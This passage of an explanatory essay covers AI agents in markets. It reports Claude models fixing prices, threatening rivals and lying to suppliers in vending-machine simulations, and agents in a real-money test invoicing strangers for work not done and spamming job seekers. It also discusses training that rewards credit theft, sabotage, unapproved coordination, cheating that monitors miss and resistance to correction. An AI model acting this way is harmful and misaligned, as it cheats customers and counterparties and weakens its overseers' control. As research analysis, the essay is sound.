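Anthropic based the incompatible-tasks test on behaviour it had already seen in a real deployment, which is a reason to think the result carries over to real business. It is less clear whether the vending-machine cartels would form there. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by reasoning that the customers were only part of a simulation, so it might behave better with real ones. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that the July results don't prove that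 Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find this reassuring. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a test from real work. A model that mistook a real market for a simulation could fix prices in it.

A test with real money gives him some support. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received 300 dollars, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than 12,000 dollars for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. No agent earned any revenue, and most chose to sleep for more than half the time. The test shows that agents will deceive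 real people under such instructions, but it offers no evidence about cartels because each agent ran its own business.

The instructions matter in the simulations too. Vending-Bench agents are told that only their final bank balance counts, and the manager in the July simulation ignored every complaint. Five days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic had reported less deceptive behaviour from Opus 5 than from its other recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic relied on its standard audits, while the Arena rewards only money. A firm might see far less collusion if it told its agents to obey competition law and checked that they did.

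Real businesses would be a better guide, but there are few to study. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs was running seven real vending machines, with total sales of just over $14,000, and monitoring them for deception and power-seeking. That is too little business to show how often rare misconduct occurs. Results also become outdated quickly. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game it played, and its successor joined none two months later.

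In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an agent market permeable if what happens in it spreads to the human economy. Vending-Bench is sealed off, so a cartel there costs no one real money. Only one of Project Deal's four markets was permeable, because people in it actually had to hand over their belongings. Tomašev and colleagues expect the markets now emerging to be vast and highly permeable, mostly because nobody is designing them to be otherwise.

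## 2004 to 2026: devices that make agreements hold

The vending-machine agents could break their agreements freely because nothing enforced them. Researchers have studied several devices that could enforce such agreements: repeated dealings, reputation, contracts, programs that read one another, and mediators. These devices change the situation so that keeping an agreement serves a party's own interest, whether or not that party cares about the others.

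The three-player game from Kundu and colleagues' experiment is a useful test for all of them. Each party either keeps one point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each party that keeps its point gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.5 | |
| Two | 1 | 2 |
| One | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| None | | 1 |

A party gets half a point more by keeping its point (defecting) than by contributing it, whatever the others do. But if all three defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 1.5 they would get if all contributed. Cheap talk can't solve this, because a promise to contribute doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

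### Repetition and reputation

If the same three parties play again and again, they can punish a defector later. Under a plan called grim trigger, everyone contributes until someone defects, and from then on everyone keeps their points. A defector gets 2 points once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of d, contributing is at least as good if

1.5 / (1 − d) ≥ 2 + d / (1 − d)

which means that d must be at least 0.5. Adding parties hardly changes this. Ten parties sharing such a pool need a d of 0.63, and no group needs more than 0.67.

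Larger groups have more trouble working out who defected. If the others notice a defection only with probability q in each round, d must be at least 1/(1 + q), or 0.8 when they notice one defection in four. If 2 percent of contributions are lost by accident, at least one goes missing in 6 percent of rounds with three parties and in 45 percent with 30. Under grim trigger, a single loss ends cooperation for good. The group can overlook occasional losses, but then a deliberate defector can pass for an unlucky contributor.

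Punishment also fails if the defector can come back under a new name. A party that defects and changes its name every round, and always finds trusting partners, gets 2 points a round instead of 1.5. If d is 0.9, charging newcomers an entry fee of about 0.56 points removes the gain, but honest newcomers lose those points too. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that some burden of this kind on newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to change.

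Reputation makes punishment possible even when parties keep changing partners, because each party can see its new partner's record. A record without context can mislead, since a party that refused to contribute may have been punishing a cheat. News of a defection also has to reach the cheat's future partners. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which such news travels through a social network. In the model, as conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

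### Contracts between learning agents

A contract can change the payoffs directly. Suppose A, B and C agree that anyone who keeps its point must give up 0.6 points, split between the other two. A lone defector now gets 1.4 instead of 2, and contributing is best whatever the others do.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents trained by reinforcement learning make contracts of this type. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the contract moves reward between them according to what they do. Hughes and colleagues' contracts fixed the agents' moves, so no agent would have agreed to clean a river while others collected the fruit. When a contract can move reward, the others can give the agent that cleans enough reward for it to benefit too.

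Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents see everything that happens and can write a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total. But the proposer gets all of the improvement. In the pool game, A can charge B and C half a point each for signing, which leaves A with 2.5 points and B and C with 1 each, the same as they would have had without a contract. B and C accept in equilibrium, but people in bargaining experiments often refuse such offers. The result also requires that only one agent can make proposals. With two proposers, one may use its contract to improve its fallback before the other's offer arrives, and the total can fall short of the maximum.

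In experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the best possible total payoff in a many-player prisoner's dilemma when they could use contracts. In the harder river game, ordinary training worked poorly with four or eight agents, probably because the proposer had to choose contracts before the others had learned how to respond to them. Results improved when the agents first practised under random contracts and only then learned which ones to propose and accept.

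The veto becomes a problem in large groups. If each party accepts a good contract 95 percent of the time, seven others will all accept it 70 percent of the time, and 29 others will all accept it only 23 percent of the time. Christoffersen and colleagues made learning easier by counting only two randomly chosen agents' answers at a time during training. Using this method outside training would bind parties that had never agreed to the contract.

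### Programs that read each other

A party that acts through software can let others read exactly how it will decide. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each party submits a program that can read the others' programs before acting. In the pool game, all three parties could submit a program that contributes its point if the three programs are identical and otherwise keeps it. If C submits a different program, A and B keep their points, and C gets at most 1 instead of 1.5. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome in which each party gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

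If programs cooperate only when their text is identical, one extra space will make them defect. Some later programs instead cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other program will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that different programs of this type also cooperate with one another. But it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

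Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. It cooperates outright 1 percent of the time, and otherwise it runs the other party's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, and then both programs cooperate.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this method fails when there is a third party. Each program then has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 1.98 more on average. Ten levels down, there are more than 900 simulations on average, and the process may never end. To guarantee that it ends, each program would have to cooperate blindly at least half the time with three parties and at least 89 percent of the time with ten, which the other parties could easily exploit.

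Simulating only one randomly chosen party doesn't always work either. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, B and C can each give all three parties 3 points or take 8 points for themselves. A can punish either of them by moving 3 of that party's points to the other. Suppose A simulates B and sees it defect. B may have defected unprovoked, or it may be retaliating because its own simulation showed C defecting. If A guesses wrong, it gives 3 points to the party that defected unprovoked.

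Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many levels deep each program simulates, so they all stop together and can reconstruct who defected first. Their method can also handle this example without a shared list, but they proved that without one, no simulation-based method can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

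Language models can already write programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

### When several parties defect together

Most of these guarantees cover only one defector at a time. Tennenholtz's program for larger groups checks the parties in a fixed order and punishes the first one whose program differs. If B and C both submit different programs, the rest punish only B, even though the punishment may need C's cooperation to work.

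Suppose A and B handle money for C. Each can be honest or skim some of it, and C can trust them or guard the money. These are the payoffs to A, B and C:

| | C trusts | C guards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both honest | 5, 5, 15 | 3, 3, 5 |
| A and B both skim | 6, 6, 0 | 4, 4, 10 |
| Only one of them skims | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |

Honesty with trust is a Nash equilibrium. If A alone starts skimming, its payoff falls from 5 to 0, and the same is true of B. But if both skim, each gets 6 and C loses everything.

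In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as one in which no group of any size can change its plans so that every member gains. Honesty with trust fails this test because A and B would both gain by changing their plans together. Skimming with guarding fails too, because all three parties would do better by moving to honesty with trust. This game therefore has no strong equilibrium in which the parties choose their moves without randomising. The prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty, as Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out in *Group Dominant Strategies*. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain if they both cooperated.

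In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a weaker standard, coalition-proof equilibrium, which only has to withstand joint defections that would themselves last. Skimming with guarding meets this standard. If all three agreed to switch to honesty and trust, A and B would soon go back to skimming, so C has no reason to agree. Everyone ends up worse off than under honesty with trust, because C can't rely on the pair. Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof, but *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) shows that some games have neither, even when the parties can coordinate their moves through shared signals.

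Groups can also undermine punishment. Suppose C defects in the repeated pool game. Under grim trigger, everyone then keeps their points forever, and each party loses half a point a round. All three would gain by forgiving C and starting again. If C expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters it.

### Mediators

In 2006 Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed using a mediator to make agreements hold even when groups of parties might gain by breaking them together. The mediator offers to act for any party that signs up, and announces in advance what it will do for every possible set of signatories. It can't fine anyone or forbid any move, and parties that don't sign up choose their own moves.

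In the pool game, the mediator can promise to contribute for all three parties if all three sign, and otherwise to contribute nothing for those who signed. If everyone signs, each party gets 1.5. A party that stays out alone gets at most 1. If two or all three parties stay out together, they can't all get more than 1.5, so signing is a strong equilibrium.

With many parties, one refusal stops all contributions. The mediator could require fewer signatures, but then each party would want the others to sign while it stays out. For example, if ten parties share the pool and the mediator contributes once nine have signed, the nine get 1.35 each and the tenth gets 2.35.

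Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, reports that in games where all parties are in the same position, there is a mediator that can achieve the largest total while withstanding any defecting group of up to k members, provided the number of parties is divisible by k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the guarantee would cover groups of up to five. With 121 members it wouldn't cover even pairs, though a mediator might still withstand them in a particular game.

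The guarantee holds for groups of any size only if the core isn't empty. The split game has an empty core because some pair could always gain by leaving, so no mediator could provide the guarantee there.

Another kind of mediator only promises payments and never acts on anyone's behalf. Suppose A and B must each choose a fast server, worth 6 points to a lone user, or a slow one, worth 4, and sharing either halves its value. The mediator promises A 10 points if both choose the fast server, and B 10 points if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, A now does best with the fast server and B with the slow one, so they choose different servers and the mediator pays nothing. Tennenholtz notes that such promises require no payment only when the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Full contribution in the pool game is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay there.

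### Comparing the devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved within one framework that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in games like these, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue and records go back far enough. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under each device, so the theory doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate.

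To find out, they had language models play four games: the pool game, the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sellers undercut each other, and one in which an investor must trust a partner to share the returns. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points. For mediators and contracts, every agent wrote a proposal, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to sign up to the winning proposal.

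On the scale below, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that score well become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Device | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with former partners' records | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | |
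| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

One good proposal was often enough, because voting could select it. In the pool game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Mediators were harder to design for that game, and weaker models often failed to sign up even when the mediator was good.

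Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal whose agent signs such deals might value contracts but still want a different agent.

Reputation worked worst, and giving agents more information about the past made it worse still. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. If that held in an open market, an agent would gain more from a new name than from a record of cooperation. However, agents lacked records only in the first round, so they may simply have started out hopeful and become more suspicious as they played. Tewolde also suggests that reputation may have worked poorly because the agents had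 no agreed way to judge one another's records.

The near-perfect scores after selection came from populations in which the weaker models had largely disappeared, which isn't guaranteed to happen in an open market. No game had more than three players, and the experiment didn't test whether agents could defect as a group or return under false names.

### The same devices can hold a cartel together

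These devices can enforce harmful agreements as well as useful ones. If A, B and C are sellers and "contributing" means keeping prices high, the contract with the 0.6-point payment enforces a cartel, and customers pay for the extra profit. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could be misused in this way.

One possible safeguard against collusion is to let outsiders read agreements. Customers may then buy elsewhere, and new sellers can undercut the agreed prices. But openness can also help sellers collude. Anthropic's selling agents matched one another's prices by watching a public listings board. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, and found that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. It would therefore be safer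 to show agreements to customers and regulators while limiting what rival agents can learn about one another's workings.

A platform can also restrict which contracts it enforces. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents could choose only from a narrow range of contracts, such as payments for each piece of waste removed from the river. A market could allow payments for deliveries and refuse any that depend on a rival's prices. But sellers might disguise a forbidden payment as a consulting fee, and they can cooperate without a contract if they interact repeatedly. In CoopEval, repeated interaction produced nearly complete cooperation after selection, without help from a platform.

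That leaves legal liability. American and European courts won't enforce price-fixing agreements, and authorities can fine the firms that make them. If a cartel earns each member an extra half point per round and authorities catch it in one round out of ten, each member's fine must exceed about 5 points to remove the gain. Leniency programmes, which can spare the first member to confess, also give each member a reason to betray the others. But these laws mainly target agreements, and a firm that independently matches a rival's public price generally breaks no law. Holding owners liable for any high prices their agents reach would cover such cases, but it would also penalise sellers who all raised prices because their costs had gone up.

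## 2024 to 2026: what multi-agent training teaches language models

Contracts and mediators change an agent's situation. Developers can also change the agent itself by training it with other agents in games and tasks. This training made DipLLM much better at choosing moves in Diplomacy, but it involved no conversation. More recent studies also train language models on the conversation, rewarding them based on the deal they reach.

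### Episodes, opponents and rewards

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that deals with three buyers at once. An episode is one complete game, such as a negotiation that ends with or without a sale. In one episode, the item had a public list price of $34.99, and only the seller knew that it had cost $18.75. The buyers had budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, which the seller couldn't see. The seller could send seven messages in all, and at most three to any one buyer. Each buyer saw only its own conversation.

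The seller's reward was the fraction it captured of the gap between cost and list price. Selling at $32.50 earned 0.85, failing to sell earned 0, and offering to sell below cost earned −1.

A single score at the end doesn't show which message helped. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, deals with this by having the model play the same situation several times and comparing each score with the average. If four attempts earn 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the two above-average attempts somewhat more likely, especially in the first, and everything it wrote in the other two less likely. It doesn't train the model on the other players' words.

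The developer also has to choose the other players. Liu and colleagues used copies of a model that they had trained to bargain and then frozen. A frozen opponent gives the learner a steady target, but the learner may just discover that opponent's weaknesses. The developer could instead use self-play or train several different models at once, but then the best strategy for each player keeps changing.

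### Three ways to reward a group

When agents work together, the developer must decide how to turn the group's result into a reward for each agent. Suppose agents A, B and C search a program for faults and would normally find six, four and two. C could help A instead of searching, and A would then find 11. C could also put its own name on three of A's finds, or delete A's and B's notes so that each of them can report only one fault.

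| What C does | Faults credited to A, B and C | Shared reward (the total) | Relative contribution (C's share) | Winning (1 for the highest count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches alone | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 17% | 0 |
| Helps A | 11, 4, 0 | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Takes credit for three of A's finds | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 42% | 1 |
| Deletes the others' notes | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 50% | 1 |

C does best by helping if the reward is shared, and by stealing credit or destroying work under the other two schemes.

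A better measure of contribution would remove much of this problem. Without C, A and B would have found ten faults. If C helps, that total rises by five. If C either searches alone or takes credit, it rises by two, and if C deletes notes, it falls by six. The Shapley value averages differences like these. But the developer has to know what would have happened without C, which means repeating the task without it or trusting a judge that C might mislead.

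In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that each training scheme has its own hazard. Agents that share a reward may learn to defer to the group and abandon the tasks their owners gave them. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both disclosed that agents had coordinated without permission during security tests. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important part in the coordination it disclosed. Shared tasks with limits on message length may also teach agents to communicate in a shorthand that people can't follow.

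Using the same reasoning as in the table, Anderson predicts that rewarding agents for their relative contribution encourages them to exaggerate their work, free-ride on other agents' efforts, or hide their results so that nobody else can claim them. Rewarding victory encourages agents to exploit others and seek power over them. Anderson adds that an agent trained to resist manipulation by rivals may hold on to its current goal more firmly, which would also make it harder for its owner to correct.

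He doubts that adding a second model to watch for misconduct would solve the problem. If cheating still leads to high rewards, training will also favour forms of cheating that the monitor misses.

### What Anthropic removed from Claude's training

The best evidence on competitive training comes from two successive Claude models. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 had substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than Opus 4.7.

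The change also showed in the vending-machine simulation, where Opus 4.8 avoided its predecessors' deception but still fixed prices. In one run that Andon Labs describes, it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices.

Opus 4.8 was a worse trader, however. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

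The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole fall in performance. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it more often had to condense its notes and may have lost details. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

This was also not a controlled experiment, since Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one with the business exercises and one without. Still, Anthropic could examine its own training runs, and both the misconduct and the bargaining skill declined after it removed the exercises, as we would expect if its explanation were right.

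When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it tended to reason that colluding was risky or probably against the rules, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8's reasoning is less encouraging, since an agent that avoids collusion only to escape a penalty may collude when it expects none.

The improvement didn't continue steadily in later models. Claude Fable 5 again proposed cartels, and it lied to a supplier about having a lower quote. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. If so, this would be an example of the subtler misconduct that Anderson expects training to produce.

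When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training that would restore business skill without misconduct. Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record while inventing rival suppliers' bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic. Two months after that, Opus 5.5 joined no cartels but still lied to suppliers. The results don't show whether either later model received the training, so they can't show whether it works.

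### What training on negotiation achieves

Liu and colleagues' seller at first offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of episodes, but it almost stopped doing so within 12 updates. It then learned to close more deals, mostly by concentrating on fewer buyers and selling near cost. It began to test all three buyers, work out which had the most money and hold out for a high price only after about 30 updates.

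The researchers compared the trained seller, a model with 30 billion parameters, with its untrained version and with GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting:

| | Deals closed | Share of possible profit per deal | Deals made with the richest buyer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three buyers* | | | | |
| Trained seller | 82.8% | 70% | 99.5% | 0.58 |
| Untrained seller | 35.5% | 5% | 57.1% | −0.15 |
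| GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 18% | 38.2% | 0.12 |
| *Five buyers* | | | | |
| Trained seller | 70.7% | 77% | 70.7% | 0.54 |
| Untrained seller | 73.7% | 19% | 56.4% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42% | 46.5% | 0.40 |

When there were three buyers, GPT-5.1 contacted almost all of them but seldom sold to the richest. It had the information to compare them but used it poorly, much like the language models in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

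The trained seller's advantage shrank in the test with five buyers. The software had forced every buyer to open with a similarly low bid in training, but in this test the buyers chose their own opening bids. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid 64 percent of the time, which made the task easier for untrained models. The trained seller also lost more sales by holding out, including some that would have benefited both sides, though its owner still earned more on average.

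The five buyers were also related to the opponents the seller had trained against. They came from three stages of one buyer model's training, and one of those stages had supplied all the seller's training opponents. The buyers couldn't talk to one another, so the seller never faced a coalition.

An earlier study, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained the buyer model against a single seller. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while many sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and lowered them again once it could keep sellers talking. In completed deals it captured 84 percent of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4.

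The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced in training. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, but it completed only 75 percent of possible deals, compared with GPT-5.4's 91 percent. The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's average share in completed deals. The two figures can't both be right if a quarter of the talks earned nothing, but the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 whichever is correct.

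Both trained agents bluffed in the dialogues that the researchers present as successes. The buyer offered $30 and said "I can go no higher", although its budget was $56. The seller told the buyer with the $38.37 budget that it couldn't accept less than the list price, then accepted $2.49 less. People bluff when haggling too, and two dialogues can't show that training made bluffing more common. But the rewards depended only on prices, deals and rule-following, so a bluff that improved the price would always have increased the agent's reward.

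### Where the gain comes from

A seller can earn more by finding terms that suit both sides or by taking more from the buyer. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) measured both. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers in negotiations over seven to ten terms, such as the price and features of a contract. Each seller then negotiated 1,152 times with two buyers it had not met in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

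With the same settings for every size, the smallest model gained almost nothing from training and the largest gained the most. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, helped the small ones considerably. These are the changes for the two largest models, on a scale where 0 is a party's worst possible contract and 1 its best, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training:

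| Model and learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion parameters, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion parameters, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion parameters, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard rate, about nine tenths of the seller's gain came from the buyer, and the change in the combined result was too small to distinguish from chance. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was about half the seller's gain, so the combined result improved. The reward was the same in both cases and counted only the seller's result. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version once, so another run might give a different split.

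Training can also go wrong because of how the reward is designed. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two small models to imitate negotiation transcripts. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share. They attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

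### Skill with unfamiliar partners

Some of what a model learns may work only on the opponents it trained with. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers had practised against two GPT models. When the researchers raised the smallest seller's learning rate to ten times the standard, its overall score rose, but most of the gain came against the GPT buyer rather than Claude. The seller also began leaking fragments of the computer code for its formal offers into 92 percent of its messages.

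The training also transferred weakly to used-car sales, a subject the researchers had kept out of it. Only two of the eight sellers trained at the standard and tripled rates improved by more than chance would explain, though with 128 car negotiations per seller, the test could have missed small gains.

The Concordia contest tested agents' general skill at cooperating with unfamiliar partners, following the approach of Melting Pot. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams entered agents in 2024. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the software around the model, such as its memory and instructions, and did not train it, so the contest tested agent designs rather than the effects of training.

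The agents played through five kinds of text-based story. Merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, friends chose a pub, contestants played small games on a reality show, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Each entrant played some games in the majority and others as a lone newcomer. The organisers used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen for the final evaluation.

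The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion.

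Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their designs to those scenarios. The average score is a poor guide to what current agents could do, because the model sometimes failed to produce relevant text at all and today's models are far stronger. The gap between practice and final scores remains more relevant, because a developer who trains a model on a fixed set of games can make the same mistake.

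Agents can also apply a lesson where it doesn't fit. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that added lessons from a series of increasingly complex games to language models' instructions, without changing the models themselves. The models' payoffs were more than 27 percent lower than without the lessons. They had apparently learned from early games, where defecting was the best strategy, to expect defection in later games where cooperation could have worked.

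### The case for training and the case for caution

An agent that has never practised against dishonest opponents is easy to cheat, as Opus 4.8 showed when it paid fraudulent suppliers. Training can reduce this weakness. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer earned 0.70 against sellers told to beg and 0.50 against sellers told to insult it, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.38 and 0.13. Tougher bargaining doesn't have to reduce the number of deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five leading models, the one that opened aggressively and then conceded gradually got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals.

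Training with other agents might also prevent needless conflicts, such as those in Anthropic's test with three incompatible programming tasks. Newer models reached truces far more often, but the test results don't show what in their training made the difference.

However, a bargaining reward reinforces whatever raises the score, including lies and cartels, and what a model learns may carry over beyond the game. Some of the benefit also disappears if everyone trains. At Tabacof and Joglekar's standard rate, the largest seller gained 0.078 and its buyer lost 0.072. If trained buyers did the same to sellers and the effects simply added up, each side would be only 0.006 better off. Each would still have reason to train, because an untrained agent would lose to a trained one. At the tripled rate, the same calculation leaves each side 0.041 better off, so how much both sides gain depends on whether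 training teaches agents to find better terms or only to take a larger share.

Changing the training method may help. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning turned initially cooperative language models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced models. The alternative, Advantage Alignment, accounts for how an agent's actions affect what the other player learns to do. In three two-player dilemmas, agents trained this way earned higher joint payoffs and were hard for greedy opponents to exploit.

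Those games had no third party who could lose when the two players cooperated. Two sellers trained to cooperate reliably and punish exploitation would be as good at keeping a cartel together as at working on a joint project.
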